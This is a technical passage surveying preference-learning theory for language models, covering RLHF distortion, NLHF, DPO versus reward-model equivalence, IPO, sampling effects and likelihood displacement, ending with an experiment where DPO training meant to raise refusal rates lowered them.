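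With a KL constraint, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in $\kappa$. Suppose $\kappa=10$ and there are three responses. Almost all users value $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.1 and $b$ at 0, but one user in 6,400 values $b$ at 1 and the others at 0. If nearly every comparison involves $c$, the scores of $a$ and $b$ depend on how often each beats $c$. Both almost always lose, but the one user in 6,400 gives $b$ a slightly higher score than $a$. This would be harmless if the policy could produce $c$, but suppose the reference policy almost never does and splits its probability between $a$ and $b$. A policy that must stay near the reference is then limited to $a$ and $b$, and maximizing the learned reward moves it to $b$, whose average utility is about 640 times lower than that of $a$. At $\kappa=4.6$, the same construction gives a factor of about 6. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion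 can be unbounded for any $\kappa$ if developers don't draw the two responses in a pair independently.

Nash Learning from Human Feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues introduced, attains the minimum distortion. It does not use a single score, but looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in more than half of direct comparisons. The best permitted policy is one of the opponents, so NLHF must win at least half of its comparisons against it. Replacing $\sigma$ with the two straight lines turns this into a bound of $D(\kappa)$ on the distortion, which holds for every reference policy, KL limit and choice of pairs. In the earlier example with three responses and no KL limit, NLHF always answers A, regardless of the pair counts, because A beats both other responses.

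The exponential bound may not describe deployed systems, because it requires a large mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those that the reference policy produces. Developers often draw the compared responses from something close to the reference policy. When the two coincide, Gölz and colleagues know of no lower bound worse than the one for RLHF without a KL constraint, and they leave that case open. The mismatch is easier to find in Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the same Bradley-Terry loss to users' votes. It deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its ranking could change depending on which models it pairs and how often.

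The minimum of $D(\kappa)$ also assumes that developers know nothing about the user. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, drop this assumption, since chatbots with user accounts have access to settings and stored memories. Their algorithm learns one policy that depends on which of several overlapping groups a user belongs to, and it achieves the bound of $D(\kappa)$ within every group at once. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite response, and the KL limit allows the policy to give that response every time, the distortion for that group approaches 1. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring utility from held-out ratings. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF.

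## Testing when DPO gives the same policy as a reward model followed by reinforcement learning

Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as a way to get the same policy as reinforcement learning with a fitted reward model, but with less computation. To check whether the policies match, a developer can list the derivation's assumptions, drop one at a time and solve for both policies again. If both methods have unlimited comparisons, any difference comes from the losses and not from noise in the data.

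DPO gives the same policy as a reward model followed by reinforcement learning if the policy can represent every probability distribution. The implicit rewards can then take any values, up to a constant that cancels in every comparison, so minimizing the DPO loss over policies is equivalent to minimizing the reward model's loss over unrestricted scores. If $\hat r$ denotes the scores that minimize this loss, the policy with implicit reward $\hat r$ is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\hat r/\beta)/Z$, which is also the optimum of the KL-regularized objective with reward $\hat r$.

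The proof requires a policy that can represent every distribution, comparisons that connect all the responses the policy might give, and training that reaches the minimum. It does not require the Bradley-Terry model to be true. If that model is false, both methods fit the same wrong scores and reach the same wrong policy.

### A policy with too few parameters

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can't represent every distribution over them. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, derived what DPO does in that case. Let $p_{ij}=\sigma(r_i-r_j)$ be the true probability that people prefer response $i$ to response $j$, let $q_{ij}(\theta)=\sigma(h_\theta(i)-h_\theta(j))$ be the probability that the policy's implicit rewards give, and let $n_{ij}$ be the number of comparisons. The expected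 DPO loss is

$$\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,q_{ij}(\theta)\big)+H(p_{ij})\Big],$$

where each KL divergence compares the true and predicted chances of a win. The entropy $H(p_{ij})$ does not depend on $\theta$, so only the KL terms matter.

DPO therefore projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that the policy can express, picking the closest one with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it. If the policy can express the true reward, every KL term is zero at that reward and the weights make no difference. If it can't, which statisticians call misspecification, the weights determine which pairs DPO fits well at the expense of others.

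Their example has three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy is uniform, $\beta=1$, and the trained policy has a single parameter:

$$\pi_\theta \propto (e^{\theta},\,e^{-\theta},\,1).$$

Its implicit rewards are $\theta$, $-\theta$ and 0, up to a constant. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

$$2n_{12}\big[\sigma(2\theta)-\sigma(-1)\big]+n_{13}\big[\sigma(\theta)-\sigma(1)\big]+n_{23}\big[\sigma(2)-\sigma(-\theta)\big]=0.$$

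Suppose annotators compare responses 1 and 3 fifty times and each of the other pairs five times. The solution is then $\theta=0.40$, because most of the data compares responses 1 and 3, and response 1 wins 73% of those comparisons. Increasing $\theta$ is the only way to raise response 1 relative to response 3, but it also lowers response 2, the best of the three.

| Policy | θ | Probabilities of responses 1, 2 and 3 | Average reward | KL-regularized objective |
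|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, pair (1,3) compared 50 times, the others 5 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Best policy in the one-parameter family | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 1.42 | 1.15 |
| Best policy of any kind | – | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | 1.58 | 1.31 |

With the unequal counts, DPO ranks the best response last and leaves the policy worse than it was before training. The failure disappears when the counts are equal. The sign of $\theta$ changes when annotators compare responses 1 and 3 about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs.

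Reinforcement learning on the true reward cannot lower the average reward in this way. The reference policy belongs to the family and scores 1.00 on the objective, so the best policy in the family scores at least 1.00. The KL penalty only subtracts from the score, so the best policy's average reward is at least 1.00.

Gopalan and colleagues found this flaw by derivation, and neither scarce data nor a poor optimizer can explain it. However, their comparison assumes that the reward model learns the true reward. A reward model that could only produce scores of the form $(s,-s,0)$ would fit $s=0.40$ to the same data, and reinforcement learning would then produce the same bad policy. The two-stage method has an advantage only where the reward model is more flexible than the policy. Developers usually build both from similar language models, so the size of that advantage has to be measured.

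### AuxDPO

The proposed repair, AuxDPO, relies on a fact about reinforcement learning when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays close to the reference. To first order, the policy it reaches depends on the reward only through the sum

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

Two rewards with the same sum lead to the same policy. In the example the gradients are 1, −1 and 0, so the sum is $(r_1-r_2)/3$. Reinforcement learning therefore gives the same policy for the rewards $(1,2,0)$ and $(-0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$. The policy can express the second reward exactly by setting $\theta=-0.5$, but it can't express the difference between the two, $(1.5,\,1.5,\,0)$. When DPO is fitted to the first reward, this difference distorts $\theta$.

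AuxDPO adds a trainable offset $\delta(y)$ to each implicit reward and requires the sum above to equal zero when the offsets replace $r$. In the example, the offsets become $(1.5,\,1.5,\,0)$ and $\theta$ becomes −0.5. Together they reproduce all three preference probabilities exactly, so the pair counts no longer affect the result. After training, the developer discards the offsets and keeps the policy, whose average reward is 1.20. Training moves $\theta$ in the right direction but only about half as far as it should, since the exact optimum in this family is close to $\theta=-1$. The approximation behind AuxDPO is rough at $\beta=1$ and improves as $\beta$ grows.

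Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how often each model scored the preferred response in a pair higher than the rejected one. AuxDPO improved this accuracy more than DPO did in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data. When the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, was trained on a dataset other than RewardBench 2, DPO lowered its accuracy on that benchmark by 8%, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%.

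They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to chemistry. Before training with either method, the model got 25.4% right. After training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, it got 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on MMLU-Pro's own questions, it got 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

These gains are large, but the theory may not explain them. It covers the case where possible responses far outnumber parameters, while the experiments apply offsets only to responses in the dataset, which are far fewer than the parameters. The public release of UltraFeedback has about 340,000 comparisons, and the model has 8 billion parameters. The gradients for so few responses are very likely to be linearly independent, in which case only offsets of zero satisfy the constraint exactly. The model can then also express almost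 any implicit reward on its training responses, so the failure in the three-response example could not occur on them. For large models, the implementation replaces the constraint with a penalty in each batch and adds a small bonus that keeps the offsets away from zero.

AuxDPO had a clear advantage when the researchers trained only the last block of the network or a small adapter. This result does fit the theory, because both restrictions limit what the policy can express. None of the experiments included a reward model and reinforcement learning, so they do not show how close AuxDPO comes to the policy it is meant to match.

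### Policies short of the minimum

Suppose the policy can again represent every distribution, but training stops before the minimum. DPO and the KL-regularized objective have the same best policy, but they may rank other policies differently.

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give a counterexample with three responses. People prefer $a$ to $b$ 90% of the time and $b$ to $c$ 60% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model holds. The reference policy gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and $\beta=1$. To give DPO favorable conditions, they compute its loss on fresh pairs, with one response from the trained policy and one from the reference.

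| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of $a$, $b$ and $c$ | 0.60, 0.07, 0.33 | 0.56, 0.43, 0.01 |
| DPO loss | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Win rate against the reference | 69.3% | 70.8% |
| KL from the reference | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Average reward minus KL (with $r(b)=0$) | 0.31 | 0.36 |

Policy 1 has the lower loss, but it wins less often and has moved further from the reference, so it is worse on both of the things the loss stands in for. Drawing both responses from the reference gives the same ordering, with losses of 0.84 and 0.93.

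The reason is how the two policies treat $b$ and $c$. The true reward gap between them is 0.41. The implicit reward gap is −1.77 under Policy 1, which has the wrong sign, and 3.54 under Policy 2, which has the right sign but is much too large. The DPO loss measures errors in predicted preferences, so it penalizes Policy 2's exaggeration more than Policy 1's wrong sign. Someone who only reads the model's responses benefits from the exaggeration, because Policy 2 almost never gives $c$.

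The mismatch is more severe when the comparisons leave out some responses. Zhang and Ranganath describe a dataset that contains only $a$ and $b$, both much better than $c$. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of $\pi(a)$ to $\pi(b)$. With reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a reward gap of 1 and $\beta=1$, the loss is lowest when this ratio is 4.1. A policy that gives $a$ 80% and $b$ 20% roughly achieves this, but so does one that gives $a$ 0.8%, $b$ 0.2% and $c$ 99%. The reference never produces $c$, so an explicit KL penalty would be infinite for the second policy. DPO can also have the wrong optimum when every response is covered, as in Gopalan and colleagues' example, where the reference was uniform.

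Researchers had already reported that DPO's loss and win rate could move in different directions, and that stopping after one epoch often worked better than choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Zhang and Ranganath offer their analysis as an explanation of these results, and recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate.

Their own experiments suggest that reinforcement learning's better optimum is of limited use in practice, because training doesn't get near it. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on two preference datasets that a judge model had relabeled, so that the true preferences were known. Reinforcement learning fell well short of the win rates that its optimum predicts, and DPO did too when $\beta$ was small. Replacing the learned reward with the judge's own preferences did not help. Across the reinforcement learning runs, the final training loss predicted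 win rate, but the value of $\beta$ and the accuracy of the preference model did not.

### Which responses annotators compare

When the Bradley-Terry model is false, the scores that both methods fit depend on the choice of pairs, as in the earlier reward-model example. The model can fail even when people's preferences contain no cycle. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C 77.8% of the time. If the real figure were 70%, the responses would still rank A, B, C, but no scores could reproduce all three percentages.

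Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this by adding up the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. The sum is zero for every triple exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds, and in the example it is 0.41. Their bound on DPO's unavoidable excess loss has two terms, one for the limited capacity of the scores and one for the average square of this sum. A larger network can shrink the first term but does not affect the second.

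Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) is a variant of DPO intended to avoid relying on the Bradley-Terry model. It maximizes the policy's average win rate minus the usual KL penalty. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study how its optimum depends on the responses that annotators see. If each response in a pair comes independently from a distribution $\mu$, and $P_{ij}$ is the probability that people prefer $i$ to $j$, the optimum is

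$$\pi^*(i)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_j \mu_j P_{ij}\Big).$$

The sum is response $i$'s average win rate against whatever the developers sampled. (Chen and colleagues write $\beta$ for the inverse of the coefficient used here.)

The effect appears in the population from that example, in which A beat both B and C with 60% of the votes but everyone preferred B to C. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta=0.1$, IPO gives A a probability of 33%, B 65% and C 2% if developers sample the three responses equally. If they sample A and B 45% of the time each and C 10%, the same preferences and the same objective formula give A 61%, B 37% and C 2%. A is the most likely response only when C makes up less than a fifth of the samples.

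Chen and colleagues prove that for every fixed sampling distribution $\mu$, there is a set of preferences under which a response that beats every other does not get the highest probability. For some preferences with a consistent order, the best response can rank anywhere except last, depending on $\mu$. Whenever one response beats every other, some choice of $\mu$ does rank it first, but developers would need to know a good deal about the preferences to find that $\mu$.

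If the Bradley-Terry model holds, IPO always ranks the responses correctly, but the probability ratios between them still depend on the sampling. With rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and $\beta=0.1$, IPO makes the best response 7.7 times as likely as the next best under equal sampling, and 9.7 times as likely if the best response makes up 90% of the samples. For DPO with an unrestricted policy, this ratio is $e^{1/\beta}$ however developers choose the pairs.

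The dependence matters more when developers repeat the training and draw new responses from the latest policy. Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next 60% of the time. If all new comparisons come from the current policy and the reference stays fixed, Chen and colleagues' stability condition implies that the uniform policy is unstable when $\beta$ is below 0.058, and the probabilities keep circling around it. If the reference is instead a geometric average that gives the current policy 90% of the weight, this happens when $\beta$ is below 0.13. Chen and colleagues found similar oscillations when they iterated the formula on preferences built from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, but did not train language models this way.

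### A disputed condition on the reference policy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence fails for another reason, namely a reference policy that strongly disfavors the preferred responses. Write $d=\log\pi(y_w)-\log\pi(y_l)$ for how much a policy favors the preferred response in a pair, and $\Delta r$ for the reward gap. The optimum of the KL-regularized objective has

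$$d^*=d_{\text{ref}}+\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

Their Theorem 3.5 states that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if $d^*$ is positive for every pair in the dataset.

A case with two responses is enough to test this. Let $d_{\text{ref}}=-3$, $\Delta r=1$ and $\beta=1$. The reference makes the worse response 20 times as likely as the better one, and the condition fails because $d^*=-2$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better response wins 73.1% of an unlimited number of comparisons, so the expected DPO loss is

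$$L(d)=-0.731\log\sigma(d+3)-0.269\log\sigma(-d-3).$$

The derivative of the DPO loss is $\sigma(d+3)-0.731$, which is zero at $d=-2$, so DPO reaches the same policy as reinforcement learning. With any other reference, the same calculation gives $d=d_{\text{ref}}+1$, so the two policies match whatever the sign of $d^*$.

If the better response wins every recorded comparison, the loss has no minimum and DPO moves past the intended optimum. This also happens with $d_{\text{ref}}=3$, where the theorem's condition holds. The condition does not predict whether DPO succeeds under either kind of label.

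The full proof, in the paper's Appendix D, depends on changing the labels halfway through. Yang and colleagues use preference probabilities in Bradley-Terry proportions to show that the methods agree when the condition holds. They then show that the methods disagree when it fails by raising $d$ slightly above $d^*$ and computing the change in loss from recorded winners alone. In the example, raising $d$ from −2 to −1 lowers that loss by 0.186. This step doesn't use the violated condition, and the loss would fall by the same amount with any reference policy. With Bradley-Terry labels, the same change in $d$ raises the loss by 0.083. A later formula in the same appendix gives DPO's optimum as $d_{\text{ref}}+\Delta r/\beta$, which is also the reinforcement learning optimum.

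Yang and colleagues are right that the trained policy may still give the worse response a higher probability. In the example, the worse response is 7.4 times as likely, and a developer might well object to that. But this is a property of the KL-regularized objective, so reinforcement learning has it too. According to Wills and colleagues, if the DPO loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest that any predictor could reach, the share of comparisons in which the policy shifts from the reference toward the response people chose is within $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ of the largest possible share. This guarantees only the direction of the shift, so the preferred response can remain the less likely one.

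Yang and colleagues also measured how common such pairs are. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference and $\beta=0.1$, $d^*$ was zero or negative for 45.5% of pairs in their dataset. The reward term $\Delta r/\beta$ averaged only 0.20, while $d_{\text{ref}}$ had a standard deviation of 46.7. Differences in length probably cause much of that spread, because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, and longer responses have more tokens. An average of 0.20 implies an average reward gap of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would choose the better response only 50.5% of the time at that gap, so the scores were probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale. If they weren't, we can infer little from the 45.5% about how often the true optimum favors the worse response.

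Their alternative, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), deliberately changes the objective by subtracting a margin inside the DPO loss, so that the policy must favor the preferred response by more. The margin is proportional to $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)+1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$, which would be extremely large for whole responses, so the experiments presumably used some normalized probability. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons and DPO won 28.9%.

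The gap was wider when Yang and colleagues deliberately degraded the reference by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20 to 40% of the data. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, DPO's length-adjusted win rate was between 15 and 17%, while CPO's was between 24 and 28%. They take this as support for their theorem, but the KL-regularized optimum has a bad reference's faults whichever method finds it. Running reinforcement learning from the same degraded references would show whether DPO had moved away from that optimum or towards it.

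## Finding what DPO converges to on a finite set of comparisons

Preference datasets for language models usually compare only two of the enormous number of possible responses to each prompt. To find what DPO converges to on such data, a developer can write out the loss for the recorded pairs, find every policy that minimizes it, and check how much probability those policies give to responses that appear in no pair. A policy can minimize the loss even if it is far from the reference policy and almost never gives the preferred responses.

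### Why β loses its effect

For a single recorded comparison, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(g)$, where

$$g=h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]$$

is the gap in implicit reward. The best $g$ is infinite, as it was for a reward model, and here that means a policy that never gives the losing response.

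Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that this makes the KL penalty ineffective, because an infinite $g$ requires an infinite log-ratio whatever the value of $\beta$. In the two-response example, the reference policy gives $a$ 20% of the time. With a reward gap of 1 and a very strong penalty, $\beta=100$, the KL-regularized optimum gives $a$ 20.2% of the time. DPO trained on one record in which $a$ won pushes that probability toward 100%.

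$\beta$ does control how far the policy has moved when the loss reaches a given level. For the loss to fall to 0.01, $g$ must reach 4.6, so the log-ratio must change by 4.6 if $\beta=1$ and by 46 if $\beta=0.1$. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) also points out that $\beta$ can slow the optimizer but cannot change where it ends up.

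This can happen even when people disagree about a pair, because a single comparison always gives an observed win rate of 0 or 1. A reward model fitted to the same comparisons has the same infinite optimum, but Azar and colleagues note that in practice developers regularize it, which keeps its scores finite. With finite rewards, the KL penalty can still limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it loses the benefit of that regularization.

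They tested the argument on three responses, with one comparison per pair, in which $a$ beat $b$, $b$ beat $c$ and $a$ beat $c$. The policy had a separate logit (a score that softmax turns into a probability) for each response. After 18,000 steps, the policy trained with DPO always produced $a$, at every value of $\beta$ they tried. They derived the flaw first, then confirmed it on toy problems, and left language models to later work.

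### A finite target

IPO fixes this by using as its reward $P(y)$, the average win rate of $y$ against responses drawn from the sampling distribution $\mu$. A win rate can't exceed 1, so the reward stays finite. The loss follows in four steps.

1. The implicit rewards of IPO's optimum, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(P/\beta)/Z$, satisfy $h^*(y)-h^*(y')=P(y)-P(y')$.

2. Fit the policy to this equation by least squares, minimizing the average of $\big(h_\theta(y)-h_\theta(y')-P(y)+P(y')\big)^2$.

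3. Nobody knows $P$, so replace $P(y)-P(y')$ with the recorded outcome $I$, which is 1 if $y$ won and 0 if it lost. When $y$ and $y'$ are independent draws from $\mu$, this changes the loss only by a constant. Expanding either square gives the same cross term, proportional to the average of $h_\theta(y)\,(2P(y)-1)$.

4. Count each record in both orders, once with the winner first and once with the loser first. This gives $(g-1)^2+g^2=2\big(g-\tfrac12\big)^2+\tfrac12$.

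Dropping the constants leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)-\tfrac12\big)^2\Big].$$

The best log-ratio is now a finite distance, $1/(2\beta)$, from the reference's. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference and one always wins. A policy trained with IPO produces the winner 99.3% of the time at $\beta=0.1$, 62% at $\beta=1$ and 50.1% at $\beta=100$, so a larger $\beta$ again keeps the policy closer to the reference.

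One of the paper's examples is less convincing. Azar and colleagues describe four responses for which DPO picked $y_1$ and IPO picked $y_4$, and they attribute DPO's choice to $y_1$ beating $y_2$ 99% of the time. But $y_1$ loses to each of the other two 75% of the time, while $y_4$ beats every other response 75% of the time. If every pair is equally common, DPO with an unrestricted policy ranks responses by average win rate, as a reward model does, so it should rank $y_4$ first. Something else, perhaps an uneven sample of comparisons, must have produced the difference.

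### Responses outside the pair

A finite target determines the ratio of two responses' probabilities but not their total probability. The DPO loss doesn't determine the total either, as Zhang and Ranganath's dataset without $c$ showed. With a hard label, the loss can even be lower for the worse policy.

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, the reference policy gives each of them 25%, and $\beta=0.1$. The data contain one comparison, in which response 1 beat response 2. The reference has a loss of 0.69. Policy A, (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10), makes response 1 seven times as likely as response 2 and has a loss of 0.60. Policy B, (0.01, 0.0001, 0.495, 0.495), makes it a hundred times as likely and has a loss of 0.49, although the probability of response 1 has fallen from 25% to 1%. If response 1 has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0, the KL-regularized objective is 0.25 for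 the reference, 0.66 for policy A and −0.05 for policy B, so the policy with the lowest DPO loss is the worst of the three by the objective.

Fisch and colleagues prove the general version under two assumptions: no response appears in more than one pair, and each response has its own parameter. A policy is then a global minimizer of the DPO loss exactly when the probability of every rejected response has gone to zero and every preferred response keeps some probability above zero. Such a policy can put nearly all of its probability on text that no annotator saw. Real datasets come close to meeting the first assumption, and Fisch and colleagues argue that a network with billions of parameters comes close enough to meeting the second. Chen and colleagues prove that the DPO optimum is unique when the sampling distribution gives every response a positive probability, so the multiple optima come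 from responses that developers never sample.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, locate the problem inside the loss by splitting it in two. For a pair with gap $g$, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$ with probability $p$, a few lines of algebra give

$$-p\log\sigma(g)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-g)=\log 2-\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\,g+\mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac12\,\|\,\sigma(g)\big),$$

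where the KL divergence compares two coins with those chances of heads. The term with $p$ in it pushes the winner up and the loser down. The KL term does not depend on the label at all, and it pulls $g$ back toward zero. Applied to every pair of possible responses, it would be zero only if the policy matched the reference. DPO applies it only to the recorded pairs, so it can't hold the rest of the distribution in place.

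The split also shows why training stalls. With a hard label, $p=1$, and for large $g$ the KL term is close to $g/2-\log 2$, which cancels the other two terms. Once the ratio is large enough, the loss has almost no gradient left to raise the preferred response's probability again.

IPO has the same gap. In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) point out that multiplying both probabilities in a pair by the same factor leaves the DPO and IPO losses unchanged, so neither loss keeps $\pi(y)$ near $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. In the four-response example, the IPO loss is 0.093 for the policy that favors response 1 and 0.002 for the policy that gives it almost no probability. The IPO loss is lowest at a ratio of $e^5=148$, and the second policy's ratio of 100 is closer to that than the first policy's ratio of 7.

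The IPO paper acknowledges this in an appendix. Its uniqueness theorem assumes that the compared responses include every response the reference policy can produce, and the appendix gives a three-response example where this assumption fails and there are infinitely many solutions. One of the paper's experiments seems to have the same issue. The printed dataset contains only "$a$ beat $b$" and "$b$ beat $a$", yet the paper reports that DPO drove $c$'s probability to zero. On that dataset, neither the DPO nor the IPO loss depends on $c$'s logit, so the actual runs presumably included a comparison that $c$ lost.

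### Which minimum training reaches

A loss can have a bad minimum that training never reaches. If each of the four responses has its own logit, a DPO gradient step raises the logit of the first, preferred response, lowers the second by the same amount and leaves the other two unchanged. By the time the loss is 0.49, the policy is (0.83, 0.008, 0.083, 0.083), and the preferred response has become more likely at every step. Problems arise when responses share parameters.

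Fisch and colleagues show this with a bag-of-words model, which draws every word independently from the same list of probabilities. Suppose the vocabulary is "the", "answer", "is", "yes" and "no", all equally likely at first, and "the answer is yes" is preferred to "the answer is no". The two sentences differ in one word, so DPO raises the logit of "yes" by $s$, lowers the logit of "no" by $s$ and leaves the other logits unchanged.

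| $s$ | "the answer is yes" | "yes yes yes yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 0.20% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 0.06% | 24% |
| 3 | 0.007% | 57% |

The DPO loss decreases with each row of the table. The preferred sentence gains a little probability at first, then loses nearly all of it to a string that repeats the one word distinguishing it from the rejected sentence. A real language model takes word order into account and would not fail so crudely, but it too shares parameters across responses.

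In real models, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response tend to fall during DPO training, and researchers saw this before anyone had explained it. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) traces the observation to a 2023 note by Mitchell, one of DPO's developers, and at least half a dozen papers reported it in 2024. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the loss also falls.

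One explanation is that the rejected response dominates the gradient, but this seems to be an artifact of the choice of variable. Yan and colleagues find that the derivative of the loss with respect to $\pi(y_l)$ is larger than the derivative with respect to $\pi(y_w)$ by a factor of $\pi(y_w)/\pi(y_l)$, which becomes very large as $\pi(y_l)$ shrinks. But training changes parameters, and $\nabla_\theta\pi=\pi\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi$, so the factor cancels. DPO therefore pushes $\log\pi(y_w)$ up and $\log\pi(y_l)$ down with the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-g)$, at every point in training.

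Their toy experiment is still informative. They trained a small network on four prompts and ten responses, two of which appeared in no pair. The preferred responses gained probability at first, then lost it to the two unseen ones. The bag-of-words model predicts this rise and fall, and the network again shares parameters across several responses.

### How similar responses drag each other down

Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to one prompt and one-token answers. They used statements from the Persona dataset, which the model agrees or disagrees with. After a round of ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

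| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, and "Yes" after a space |

Earlier papers had attributed the fall to limited model capacity, multi-token responses, large datasets or the preliminary fine-tuning. Using one prompt and one-token responses rules out most of these causes. The fall also occurred in models without the preliminary fine-tuning, and with IPO.

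This happens because a language model produces a hidden vector $\mathbf{h}$ for each prompt and computes the logit of token $z$ as the inner product of $\mathbf{h}$ with that token's own vector $\mathbf{W}_z$. DPO increases the logit of the preferred token minus that of the rejected one, so it moves $\mathbf{h}$ in the direction $\mathbf{W}_{w}-\mathbf{W}_{l}$. This raises the logit of every token whose vector has a positive inner product with that direction, whether or not the token appears in the data.

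A made-up example with two-dimensional vectors shows how training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can raise the probability of "Yes". Let the vectors be (1, 0.5) for "No", (1.5, 0) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes", so the first coordinate measures how negative a word is. The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (−0.5, 0.5), which points partly toward less negative words. Each time this difference is added to $\mathbf{h}$, the logits change by −0.25 for "No", −0.75 for "Never" and +0.5 for "Yes". At $\mathbf{h}=(1,4)$, the probabilities are 80% for "No", 18% for "Never" and 1.5% for "Yes". After six additions, they are 38%, 0.4% and 62%. The gap between the logits of "No" and "Never" widens at every step, which lowers the loss.

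Razin and colleagues prove that two quantities make the preferred token fall faster. One is the inner product of the two tokens' vectors, which is large when the tokens are similar. The other measures how far the remaining tokens point along the difference, weighted by their current probabilities. For longer responses the hidden vectors matter too, and the theory leads to a score that they call centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

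$$\text{CHES}=\langle \mathbf{H}_w,\mathbf{H}_l\rangle-\|\mathbf{H}_w\|^2,$$

where $\mathbf{H}_w$ and $\mathbf{H}_l$ are the sums of the hidden vectors over all the tokens of each response. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. Getting there takes two simplifications: the proof treats hidden vectors as free parameters, and the score sets a group of coefficients to one because most of them turned out to be positive.

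The CHES score predicted the fall in preferred responses' probability well. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and trained separately on groups of 512 pairs taken from five points in the ranking. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. An earlier proposal, that pairs with few textual differences cause the fall, failed the same test.

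*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a test in which one gradient step raised the probability of the preferred response, lowered that of the rejected one and barely affected that of an unrelated response. This result, too, suggests that displacement occurs because an update to one response also changes the probabilities of responses with related meanings.

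### Training a model to refuse, and getting the opposite

The most serious consequence appeared in a safety experiment. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. For each unsafe prompt in a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, each model wrote two responses, and a judge model marked each response as a refusal or not. The researchers preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. They then trained the models with DPO on 85% of the prompts.

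On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. No pair in the data ranked compliance above refusal, and helpfulness was not a competing aim.

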